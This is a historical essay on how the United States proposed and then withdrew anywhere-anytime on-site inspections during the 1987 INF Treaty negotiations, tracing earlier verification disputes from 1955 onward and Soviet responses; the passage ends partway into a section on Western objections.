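# Washington's 1987 retreat from anywhere-anytime missile inspections

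## On-site inspection and the demands Moscow refused before 1987

In March 1987, at arms talks in Geneva, the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any site where they suspected the other side of hiding banned missiles, at short notice and with no right of refusal for the host. Moscow, after decades of refusing most inspection on its soil, accepted the principle and asked for more. On August 24 Washington withdrew much of its own proposal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed that December, gave neither side a right to inspect a site merely on suspicion.

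### The missiles, and what satellites could see of them

The treaty eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The dispute began with one of them, the Soviet SS-20, which Moscow started to deploy in 1977. The SS-20 had a mobile launcher, a range of 5,000 km and three warheads that could each hit a different target. By January 1985 at least 396 launchers were at operational bases, according to *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a history the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

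NATO had answered in December 1979 with a double decision to put 572 American missiles into Western Europe and, meanwhile, to offer Moscow talks on limiting both sides' missiles. West Germany would get 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles. The other 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles, in effect small pilotless jets, for bases in five countries. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983.

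Moscow feared the Pershing II most. The Soviets saw it as a weapon for killing their leaders at the start of a war, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". Savranskaya and Blanton recount in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for this, but nobody in Moscow believed them. The SS-20 seems to have had little strategy behind it. A former party official told American interviewers that the defense minister and a few Central Committee secretaries had decided on it without expert advice and under considerable pressure from the missile factories.

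All of these missiles rode on vehicles, which made a treaty covering them hard to verify. Earlier agreements had relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own remote monitoring by satellite, radar and signals interception. According to *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer 1985), a study by an Air Force colonel at the National Defense University, Washington held through the 1960s that verification required inspectors on the ground, which Moscow refused to accept. Once satellites could monitor launchers and aircraft well enough, Washington dropped the demand, and in 1972 the two sides signed SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

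Satellites monitor large, stationary objects well, but the SS-20 was a mobile missile 56 feet long. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that American satellites counted the canisters that held the missiles and the sliding-roof garages that housed them, not the missiles themselves. A crew could park an SS-20 in a tunnel or any fair-sized building. Estimates ranged from one to five spare missiles per launcher. SS-20 bases also looked much like those of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF talks did not cover.

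Dewey gives an example of how such doubts could affect a treaty. Suppose the West believed Moscow had 440 launchers when it really had 800. Cutting the force by half would leave Moscow with 400, not the 220 the West expected. A total ban removes the need to count, because a single visible missile is a breach, but it does not make hidden missiles any easier to find. Satellites also cannot see inside factories. Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* that unmanned sensors cannot establish whether a plant is making more missiles than a treaty allows.

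### The kinds of inspection

On-site inspection sends people to places that satellites cannot observe. The INF talks dealt with several forms of it, and the later dispute is hard to understand without knowing how they differed.

- A baseline inspection comes first. The parties exchange lists of their missiles, launchers, spares and support equipment, with the places where they keep them, and inspectors go and count.
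- At an elimination inspection they watch the host destroy or dismantle the missiles.
- A close-out inspection follows when a base or plant has given up its missiles. Inspectors check that none remain and that the work has stopped.
- A short-notice inspection takes them back to a declared site, meaning one that the host has put on its list. An American official explained the warning time as "hours rather than days". Each side has a yearly quota of such visits.
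- Portal monitoring keeps inspectors permanently at the gates and along the fence of a missile factory, where they check what leaves it.
- A challenge inspection goes to a place because the other side suspects a breach there, whether or not the place is on a list. With short notice and no right of refusal, this becomes anywhere-anytime inspection, which the United States had also written into its 1984 draft of a chemical weapons ban.

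Everything on this list except the challenge inspection depends on the host's declaration, so inspectors can learn a great deal about declared factories but nothing about undeclared ones. Dewey thought detailed procedures at a known plant were only marginally useful if the Soviets ran a secret plant elsewhere. He wanted prompt access to any suspected facility, though he called even that a partial solution.

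Others expected less from inspections. Krepon saw no point in searching for hidden weapons, since inspectors could never be sure they had found everything. Walter Slocombe, who had worked on arms control in Jimmy Carter's Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that people vastly overrated on-site inspection. Shearer's study reached the CIA in August 1985 with a cover note to the agency's director questioning why anyone would want a deal with a huge, hostile and secretive country if it was so sweeping that American security depended on inspectors.

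The doubts are fair when applied to random searches. A challenge inspection makes more sense as a follow-up to a satellite picture or an agent's report, which is how Dewey describes it.

### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

American presidents disagreed about how much undetected cheating they could accept, and therefore how much inspection a treaty needed. In 1950 Harry Truman called for "foolproof" measures, which proved unachievable. When the strategic arms talks began in 1969, Richard Nixon asked for "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States had to be able to detect a violation and respond before it created a significant military risk or upset the strategic balance. Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter kept that standard.

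In Shearer's view, relying on satellites for verification increased the temptation to strike first. Negotiators limited what satellites could count, so SALT I capped launchers but not warheads. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile, as the treaty allowed, which concentrated their forces in fewer, more valuable targets.

The Reagan administration changed the word to "effective". The Los Angeles Times observed that the administration had defined the difference in practice, if not on paper. The administration considered the verification terms too weak in both the 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests and SALT II, which Carter had signed in 1979 and the Senate never ratified. It mainly wanted on-site inspection instead.

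The case for the stricter word rested on Soviet cheating. The administration's strongest evidence was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let each side build early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, because a radar deep inside the country could guide interceptors against incoming missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward across the Soviet Union. Dewey writes that American intelligence took about 18 months to notice it because nobody was looking there. Moscow conceded the violation in 1989. Washington also charged that the SS-25 breached SALT II.

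It is less clear whether the violations mattered militarily. Dewey insisted that they often had, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff admitted, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the recent ones had no military significance. They mattered a great deal politically. In a 1986 Gallup poll, 81 percent of Americans thought Moscow had not lived up to SALT II, and any new treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate.

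Moscow had no comparable need for inspectors because it could read congressional hearings, Pentagon reports and *Aviation Week*. Shearer found it "entirely understandable" that the Soviets had never backed strong reciprocal verification. Inspection would reduce their secrecy and give them little information that was not already published.

### The "joker"

John Spanier and Joseph Nogee (1962) argued in *The Politics of Disarmament* that governments often deliberately put a "joker" in their disarmament plans, a term the other side was bound to reject. The proposer got credit for the plan, the other side got the blame for refusing it, and neither side disarmed. The Harvard Crimson's *Disarmament Prospects* credits Harold Stassen, who advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, with a similar remark, that diplomats had developed a standardized technique for talks that both sides knew to be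 futile.

The first possible example of a demand designed to be refused is the plan for international control of atomic energy that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. A writer in The New York Review of Books argued that Baruch's drafting ensured a Soviet refusal. The same writer thought the Soviets would have been too mistrustful to accept even a more generous plan, which illustrates the difficulty with the whole thesis. A term may be unacceptable because the proposer wanted it refused or because the proposer would not feel safe without it, and the two look the same to the other side. Private papers help to tell them apart, as does the proposer's conduct when the other side comes close to accepting.

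### The Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955

In the mid-1950s a five-country United Nations subcommittee (the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union) was discussing a general disarmament plan. The West wanted ceilings on armed forces and a staged ban on nuclear weapons, under international control. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted much of this, including the Western ceilings, and offered control posts at ports, railway junctions, main highways and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) concludes from declassified American papers that the two sides were then close to agreement on the main terms.

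Washington moved the other way. On May 26 Stassen presented a new plan to the National Security Council, the president's committee on defense and foreign policy. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records the plan's first point, that the United States should no longer propose to eliminate nuclear weapons. In July Eisenhower offered the Soviets "open skies", mutual aerial inspection and an exchange of military blueprints.

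On August 25, 1955, Stassen told the Soviet chargé d'affaires that Washington now considered its earlier positions "reserved and inactive". According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* of that date, he explained that Washington was neither withdrawing nor reaffirming them. In September the American delegation presented the same reservation to the subcommittee. In December a delegate recalled, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955), general acceptance of the force ceilings and considerable agreement on a staged plan, which other proposals had since superseded.

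Some of what officials said in private is damning. Over dinner on December 30, Stassen told the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that his group thought substantial disarmament would not be in the American interest. Dulles replied that in that case they could not go on much longer "pretending that we were for reduction of armament", according to his *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955). Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to drop the reservation, but mostly because it looked bad. In his *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations*, he called it clumsy and damaging, and added that the United States could get the same results without it.

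Evangelista concludes that Washington did not want an agreement in 1955. He classifies the case as what game theorists call Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers to keep arming whatever the other does, so inspection would not help. Good inspection could help in a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which both sides would rather disarm together than arm together but fail to because each fears the other will cheat. His evidence includes a June 1955 memorandum by the defense secretary, Charles Wilson. The Reagan administration refused to declassify much of it in 1982, but Evangelista obtained the full text in July 1989.

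The same files contain good evidence that nobody inserted a demand just to make Moscow refuse. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* of January 4, 1955, four months before the Soviet move, records a department official asking a committee of senior officials whether they backed what he took to be the Pentagon's idea, a plan drafted to be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". Wilson rejected this. Dulles said he assumed that they all sincerely wanted an effective plan, and that if they did not, the question would have to go to the president. General Loper, whose paper had prompted the question, agreed that the plan should be an honest effort. At the same meeting, though, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that a Soviet refusal of his agency's plan would put the onus on Moscow, so an offer could evidently be honest and still be useful to Washington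 if Moscow refused it.

The American change of mind also had a technical reason. Loper told the January meeting that no control system could fully account for the nuclear material both countries had already produced, and the stocks were growing. Eisenhower concluded in February that there was no foolproof way to abolish nuclear weapons, though he would accept one "right this minute" if anyone could show it to him, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

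The United States had made its old proposals when inspection seemed feasible, and it did not withdraw them after losing faith in them. Keeping them carried no risk while Moscow refused. The old terms had come to work like a demand designed to be rejected, although nobody had written them for that purpose. When Moscow stopped refusing, Washington had to disown its own position within four months.

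Before the ten-nation disarmament talks of 1960, the Joint Chiefs complained in the *Memorandum From Twining to Gates* that the State Department seemed to judge arms control proposals by how negotiable and politically appealing they were rather than by how they would affect American security.

### Counting inspections for a test ban, 1958 to 1963

In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the parties argued for years over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could record a tremor there but could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site.

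Moscow announced a halt to its nuclear testing in March 1958, on condition that Washington and London did the same. By that autumn all three had stopped. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the difficulties in the talks to uncertainty about verification, along with domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to outdo the other in world opinion.

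| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| November 1961 | | none |
| December 1962 | 8 or 10 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| February 1963 | 7 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| April 1963 | reportedly 30 over seven years | hint that the offer might lapse |

Most of these figures come from TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that Nikita Khrushchev made his December 1962 offer in a letter to John F. Kennedy. Kennedy replied that he was "encouraged" but needed eight or ten inspections, according to a press report reproduced by Realtime1960s. The April figure is less certain because the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* attributed it to unnamed sources.

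The American demand does not look much like a joker, which has to stay unacceptable, because Washington kept lowering its figure, from 20 inspections a year to a little over four. In August 1962, according to the IAEA, the United States and Britain also offered a second draft that banned tests everywhere except underground and required no inspection. Another reason the Western governments held out on a full ban was that they thought a treaty with weak controls would set a bad precedent for every later one, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a compilation of diplomats' recollections.

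Nobody in Washington, however, could show why the number had to be seven. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, as the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* acknowledges. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in 1963 that by asking for only seven, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few. It is hard to believe that a treaty with three inspections a year would have been worthless and one with seven sound. But Soviet conduct raises similar doubts. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer of three inspections altogether, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

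In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty was signed three weeks after the Moscow talks opened. That speed suggests neither government had been using inspection as an excuse to avoid any agreement. Both went on testing underground, and being able to do so may have been part of the treaty's appeal.

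### The zero option of 1981

The American opening position in the INF talks is the case most often called a joker. Reagan was to approve it at a National Security Council meeting on November 12, 1981. Two days earlier, *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), a CIA memorandum to the agency's director, listed two undecided issues. The first was how to handle a proposal for zero missiles.

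Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense with little faith in arms control, wanted NATO to offer to cancel its 572 missiles if Moscow scrapped every SS-20, including those in Asia, along with its older SS-4s and SS-5s. Secretary of State Alexander Haig preferred a deal that left both sides with some missiles and an equal number of warheads. TIME reported that Perle won after months of infighting. Reagan announced the offer on November 18.

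It was a lopsided bargain. According to TIME's *A New Numbers Game*, Moscow would dismantle some 350 old missiles and 250 or more SS-20s, all already deployed, while the United States would give up missiles it had not yet deployed. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from late 1982, told the West that the Soviets were "not naive people".

Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* collects testimony on what the Americans intended by the zero option. Thomas Graham, then a senior official at the arms control agency, said the administration made the offer to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed, and the deployments would go ahead". Margaret Thatcher disliked the zero option and went along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". Other officials denied designing it to be rejected, though all of them connected it with the huge antinuclear demonstrations in Western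 Europe. History News Network quotes Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, as reasoning that the most plausible way to argue for the new missiles was to show a willingness to do away with them.

Perle recalled that he had trouble selling the idea to his superior, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted the missiles in Europe and "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". If Weinberger feared this, he did not think a Soviet refusal was certain, but he plainly did not want them to accept.

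The administration's next moves were just as mixed. In the summer of 1982 its negotiator, Paul Nitze, went for a walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart and privately sketched a compromise that traded the Pershing IIs for a cut in SS-20s. TIME's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reported that Perle and Weinberger fought it and that the President and the Kremlin both rejected it. In March 1983 Washington shelved the zero option and offered equal numbers of warheads instead. Its negotiators suggested levels between 50 and 450, and in November a ceiling of 420. Moscow rejected any American deployment and walked out of the talks on November 23. If Washington had wanted only a refusal, it would have had no reason to drop the zero option, which Moscow was already refusing. Still, George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, acknowledged that the allies could not keep public support without what looked like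 a real negotiation.

Whether Washington was sincere may be the wrong question, because its officials had different aims. Nitze wanted an agreement, Weinberger wanted the missiles, and Reagan, who hated nuclear weapons, seems to have meant what he said. The same proposal could serve all three as long as Moscow refused it.

In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his condition that an INF agreement wait for limits on Reagan's missile defense program. This time Washington kept to its offer. Shultz recalled that going back on it after defending it through years of protest would have been "political dynamite". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* takes the outcome as proof that the critics who had called the offer propaganda were wrong. The outcome proves that the offer was negotiable in the end, but not that Perle or Weinberger meant it to be in 1981.

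Meanwhile, the Soviet General Staff drafted the plan to abolish all nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced in January 1986. The National Security Archive reports that, according to Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, the drafters saw it somewhat as the Americans had seen the zero option. But the plan's first stage included eliminating both sides' intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and that proposal survived.

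The American position also came to include on-site inspection. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), one diplomat recalled that the United States had never asked for it before in strategic talks with the Soviets, and that people thought it as unattainable as the zero option itself. The United States had in fact asked before, if Shearer is right about the 1960s, but the pessimism was reasonable, since Soviet policy held that each side should verify from outside the other's borders. Few people in Washington in 1981 had probably thought much about what Soviet inspectors would see at an American missile plant.

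## The American proposal of March 1987 and the Soviet acceptance

Washington had to start thinking about inspections in the winter of 1986–87. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in outline at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986 that each side could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, with none in Europe. For Moscow this meant 33 SS-20s in Soviet Asia. The two leaders also agreed in principle to verify the deal by exchanging data, watching each other destroy missiles and monitoring whatever remained, partly by on-site inspection. Shultz recalled in the Los Angeles Times that the two men "were outdoing each other on the subject of verification" and that Gorbachev pounded on the table.

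When negotiators met again in December, the Soviet side confirmed the principles but was reluctant to discuss how they would work, according to the arms control agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations*.

The American delegation in Geneva presented a draft treaty on March 4, 1987, but delayed its specific verification terms because of the allies. American missiles were, or soon would be, based in Britain, Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, so Soviet inspectors would visit those countries too, and the West Germans in particular objected. After senior officials from the five governments came to Washington, an interagency group settled the verification terms, and the delegation presented them on March 12. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* described them as probably the most sweeping verification package in the history of arms negotiations.

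### The package of March 12

Parts of the package were meant to help satellites and listening posts monitor missiles. A missile on a test flight radios back engineering measurements, known as telemetry, which the other side can use to work out how well it performs. American officials said the Soviets encoded more than 90 percent of their telemetry. Under the proposal, both sides would broadcast telemetry openly, and neither could hide missiles from the other's satellites or interfere with its monitoring devices.

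Each side would also tell the other how many missiles it had, where they were, what they looked like and how far they could fly. American intelligence badly needed this information, since it had never seen an SS-20 itself. Both sides would update it as they moved, modified or destroyed missiles.

The data would also be used in the treaty to list the areas and facilities where the missiles could be, and a missile or missile part anywhere else would be a violation. Washington wanted all the remaining Soviet missiles at a single base near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Finding one SS-20 outside that base would then prove cheating, much as finding one anywhere would under a total ban.

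Under the draft, each side's inspectors would be present when the other side destroyed or dismantled its missiles. The draft also allowed conversion, so the United States could have turned some of its Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles instead of scrapping them.

Charles Redman, the State Department's spokesman, announced "inspection and a permanent presence" at key installations but would not tell reporters whether this meant people or instruments, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*. Other officials said privately that it meant people, about 200 from each side. They would work at six to 14 of the other side's facilities, including plants that made the missiles and bases that deployed them. Other teams would make short-notice visits to declared sites, under a yearly quota that one official expected to be higher than ten.

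The package also included challenge inspections, with no right of refusal, of places where one side suspected the other of making, storing or deploying missiles. An official told the Los Angeles Times that a refusal would itself violate the treaty. Normally, inspectors who are turned away have only the suspicion they came with, and the two governments can argue about it for years. Under the American rule, a refusal would have been a breach even if the site held no missiles.

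### How far this was "anywhere, anytime"

The slogan "anywhere-anytime inspections" was broader than the missile proposal. That summer the White House used it in a briefing paper for Reagan (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Important History Pre-1987*) to describe the similar provision in its draft chemical weapons ban. People soon used it for the missile proposal too.

"Anytime" meant at short notice, up to a quota of suspect-site inspections. The arms control agency describes the American position in June 1987 as limiting "anywhere" to facilities that might hold intermediate-range missiles and that the two governments owned or operated, on their own territory or in countries that hosted the missiles. This excluded American bases in countries such as Japan and South Korea.

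Because the Soviet state owned its country's industry, the phrase "owned or operated" covered practically every Soviet factory. American missile makers were mostly private companies. Read literally, the clause would have let American inspectors into an undeclared Soviet plant but kept Soviet inspectors out of an undeclared American one unless the government owned or ran it.

Washington may not have meant it so literally. Elsewhere the same history describes the proposal as covering "any site in either country" where such missiles could be, and it lists Soviet access to private property among the concerns that later made the administration hesitate. Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas thought Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants. Pentagon officials doubted that a law was needed, and Redman said it was too early to tell. The administration had evidently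 made the offer before working out how to carry it out at home.

### What Washington expected

The Los Angeles Times reported the day after the package's release that few American officials believed the Kremlin would accept it in every detail. Some outside experts thought the measures went beyond what the treaty needed and feared that Soviet objections would kill it.

One official did consider what would happen if Moscow accepted. The official said the Soviets could in principle demand to visit CIA headquarters, and the United States would then demand to visit the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The official expected "mutual restraint" and did not think the Soviets would start such an exchange, since they had more to lose than to gain from it.

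This is deterrence applied to inspection, and it could well have protected the CIA. An inspector at Langley would have learned little about SS-20s or Pershings, so everyone would have recognized the visit as a provocation. Deterrence would have worked less well for an aircraft plant or a shipyard with a building large enough to hold a missile. The Soviets could have had both a plausible suspicion about such a site and a strong interest in its unrelated secrets, and Washington could not easily have called the visit frivolous. None of the elements that Redman announced limited what inspectors could look at once inside.

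Richard Perle, who had pressed for the zero option in 1981, argued more broadly that the United States, as a much more open society than the Soviet Union, had more to learn from access to the other side's facilities. He dismissed the danger to American secrets: "We're not going to give Soviet inspectors the blueprints for weapons." A Defense Department verification expert told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon was not afraid that the Soviets would accept, and that the benefits would far outweigh the risks.

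Perle was probably right about which side would learn more. Slocombe, no ally of his, also thought that verification provisions served American interests almost exclusively. But the argument is about the average facility, and the people who ran the most secret American plants, whose objections would soon become important, had no reason to care about the average. Shearer had already cited the same imbalance as one reason Moscow had never backed reciprocal inspection. A Soviet government that now accepted it must have wanted something else enough to give up secrets for it.

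Shultz seems to have anticipated the trouble. "It's easy to talk about verification," he said that week, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter."

Officials who counted on a Soviet refusal also had recent evidence against them. In September 1986, in Stockholm, the Soviet Union and 34 other countries had agreed to inspections of large military exercises. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, a state could send four officers on a challenge inspection and the host had no right to refuse them. The agreement took effect on January 1, 1987. Its terms were much less demanding than those of the missile package. Yearly limits kept inspections rare, with only five carried out among the 35 countries in 1987, and troops on a scheduled exercise are less secret than a missile factory. But Moscow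 had already conceded the principle that Americans expected it to resist most.

### Gorbachev raises the bid

For the first month, the arms control agency recalled, Soviet negotiators asked many questions about the American draft but revealed almost nothing about their own position. Gorbachev, however, had been warning American visitors that they might find the Soviets "more demanding than you are".

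Shultz went to Moscow in mid-April, during a scandal over alleged Soviet spying at the American embassy there and despite a Senate resolution urging him not to go. On April 14 he told Gorbachev that he was concerned about verification, and Gorbachev offered a more thorough system than the Americans were ready for, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that has published the record. According to a Radio Moscow commentary broadcast six days later and translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Worldwide Report* (1987), Gorbachev had kept asking Shultz what the Americans were afraid of. The commentary said he wanted inspection to extend to military bases in third countries and to the places where each side stored and manufactured its missiles.

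That evening Shultz met Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, with Perle among the American advisers. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shultz argued that both sides should give up their last 100 warheads, partly for the sake of verification. Washington had proposed the most intrusive inspections in history a month earlier, but Shultz now used their cost as an argument for a simpler treaty. He hoped that Soviet experts would think about "the complications and expense" of intrusive inspection if some missiles remained.

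Shevardnadze did not seem worried about inspection. He said Gorbachev's April 10 speech in Prague seemed to match the American proposals, so there should be "no particular problem on verification". A Soviet draft treaty would follow. In their exchange about the missiles, neither minister mentioned quotas, notice periods or suspect sites, the details on which any disagreement would have arisen. Shevardnadze's deputy did remark that some of the points Shultz had listed as agreed were not.

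The Soviets got good publicity out of the visit. Their spokesman, Gennadiy Gerasimov, told reporters on April 16 that Moscow had made unexpected offers and that the Americans had come unprepared to discuss them. Gorbachev was less pleased in private, and told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that same day that the conversation had been "good but empty".

### The Soviet draft of April 27

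The Soviet delegation presented its draft treaty on April 27. The next day its negotiator, Alexei Obukhov, told a press conference at the Soviet mission in Geneva that he favored "verification and inspection everywhere". According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal*, he said inspectors would go to the sites where each side dismantled and eliminated missiles, and to test ranges, depots, factories and military bases, including bases in third countries.

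Parts of the Soviet draft went further than the American one. It made inspections of training sites and test ranges mandatory. It also covered American bases in third countries, and private plants as well as those that the government owned or had under contract. The American wording left these places out or left their status unclear, and the Soviets had found those gaps, whether or not they expected Washington to agree to their terms.

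The arms control agency reported that the Soviet draft included most of the American measures in some form, but not inspection of suspect sites or a baseline inspection to check the first exchange of data. The draft left many details to a separate inspection protocol, which the Soviets did not supply. "Everywhere" in Obukhov's press conference therefore covered many kinds of facility, but did not yet include a right to inspect any place that aroused suspicion.

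On June 1 the two delegations combined their drafts into one text, with brackets around everything still in dispute. Soviet ideas on baseline inspection had by then moved closer to the American ones, but the sides still disagreed about how to count inspections. Moscow wanted a single quota for all visits to declared facilities. Washington wanted separate quotas for different kinds of visit, and no quota at all for baseline inspections or for watching the destruction of missiles. Under a single quota, each visit to watch missiles being destroyed would have left one fewer available for a surprise inspection.

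The two positions on suspect sites "differed radically", according to the agency. The Americans wanted mandatory inspections in both superpowers and the host countries, with the limits already described. The Soviets, who had left the matter out in April, now demanded access to American military bases in all third countries and to any site in the areas of Western Europe where American missiles were deployed, whether or not the United States owned it. In public they claimed a broader right to inspect any American base or manufacturing plant anywhere.

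That demand covered only places on the Western side. A treaty that gave both sides the same rights would presumably have opened Soviet bases in Eastern Europe too, but in making the demand the Soviets were not agreeing to let Americans inspect any building they chose in the Soviet Union.

### Double zero

While the delegations argued about inspection, the treaty was getting simpler. The Americans had always said they would prefer no intermediate-range missiles at all to 100 warheads on each side. The Soviets also had two types of shorter-range missiles, with ranges between 500 and 1,000 km, the SS-12 and the SS-23. The United States had none. Gorbachev offered in April to eliminate them. Shultz wanted to keep an American right to match whatever the Soviets kept, and he had to ask the allies before answering.

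The consultations took until June. According to the National Security Archive, the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, was the NATO leader most in favor of eliminating both classes of missile, and Margaret Thatcher was the most doubtful. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed a worldwide ban on the shorter-range missiles on June 12, and the American delegation formally proposed it four days later. On June 17, a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, told the American negotiator Maynard Glitman over lunch that he would informally take a proposal to eliminate both classes worldwide back to Moscow if the Americans agreed to destroy their missiles rather than convert them. Glitman soon sent him a positive but unofficial reply.

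Gorbachev told the Politburo on July 9 that the Soviet Union would accept global double zero. He made it public on July 22 in an interview with *Merdeka*, an Indonesian newspaper, and his negotiators confirmed it in Geneva the next day.

July is a safer date for the Soviet offer than April 14, when the National Security Archive says Gorbachev made it in conversation with Shultz. The Archive suggests that Shultz failed to grasp the offer because he had no instructions on the subject. If Gorbachev did make the offer then, his officials had not grasped it either. Shevardnadze reaffirmed the formula of 100 warheads in Asia that same evening. Two days later Gerasimov told the press that the Soviet Union needed those warheads because of American nuclear forces in Japan and South Korea, and the draft of April 27 kept them.

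Double zero changed the case for inspection. As long as each side kept some missiles, it would also need factories to make spares and crews to test them, and inspectors would have to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity. Under a complete ban, production and testing could both stop. The Americans had been making this point to Moscow since the spring, and they now had to apply it to their own proposals. When the Soviets accepted double zero, they listed several remaining "artificial obstacles" to a treaty and said, among other things, that the verification procedures would have to be modified.

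### Why Moscow was willing

The Soviet papers give clearer reasons for Gorbachev's interest in a treaty than for his generosity about inspection. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop tying the missiles to other issues, mainly because of American politics. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, and that only a major new initiative would get an agreement out of his administration. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a bold offer would help to offset the bad impression this would make in Europe. Gorbachev hoped to go on to a treaty halving strategic weapons in 1988. He was ready to give up a lot for the first step, since the final treaty required Moscow to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington. Savranskaya and Blanton call it a "hugely unequal agreement"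 that Soviet leaders nevertheless judged to be in their country's interest, partly because it removed the Pershing IIs.

Inspection fits this pattern. The Americans had made it a condition of the treaty, so Gorbachev would have lost the treaty by refusing. Accepting it publicly also put Washington on the defensive, as Radio Moscow's commentary shows. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position became a symbol of growing trust. Gorbachev could have had all these motives at once, and he stood to gain from asking the Americans to open their bases and factories even if he did not believe they would.

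### How much Moscow had accepted by August

American and Soviet records support a less dramatic account of the Soviet acceptance than the usual one. The National Security Archive writes that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal. A U.S. Department of Defense summary states more cautiously that by July the Soviets had agreed in principle to some of the American provisions. The details in the arms control agency's history mostly support the Defense Department's version.

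| Measure | American position | Soviet position by early August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Full data before and after reductions | Agreement in principle since Reykjavik, but months of delay in working on the format |
| Watching missiles destroyed | No quota | Agreement in principle, but within a single quota for declared sites |
| Baseline inspection | No quota | Absent from the April draft, closer to the American view by June |
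| Visits to declared sites | Short notice, separate quotas | Agreement to visits under the single quota, no agreement on short notice |
| Suspect sites | Both countries and the host countries, with a quota and no refusal | Absent from the April draft, then a demand for access to American bases abroad and sites in Western Europe |

The agency had an interest in making Soviet acceptance look limited. It wrote its history in March 1988 for a Senate that was about to consider a treaty without suspect-site inspections, and it would have been awkward to report that Moscow had been ready to grant them. But the agency also conceded, against that interest, that the Soviet draft was more intrusive than the American one in several places. The Soviets began explaining their verification position between June 16 and July 2, so they may have accepted more in the negotiating room than the written drafts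 show.

The Archive is right that the Soviets stopped opposing inspection in principle, and that Gorbachev offered Shultz more than Shultz was ready to take. This broke with four decades of Soviet policy. It is less clear that Moscow had accepted the specific American clause, which allowed inspection of any suspicious site on Soviet soil, at short notice and with no right of refusal. The later talks on detailed inspection rules, for which the Americans presented a draft on September 14, suggest that it had not. Soviet negotiators at first opposed short notice even for declared sites, arguing that the host needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. They also initially assumed that inspectors would simply count the missiles their hosts showed them. By then Washington had withdrawn its demand for anywhere-anytime inspection, so Moscow never had to say whether it would agree to it.

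## Who in the West objected to Soviet inspectors, and why

The American proposal was running into trouble at home and among allies while Soviet negotiators worked out their reply. In the summer of 1987, Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, told defense writers at a breakfast that the prospect of Soviet inspectors walking through American production plants was dividing the intelligence community and raising questions in the "minds of some of our allies" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *In Focus*, August 5, 1987).

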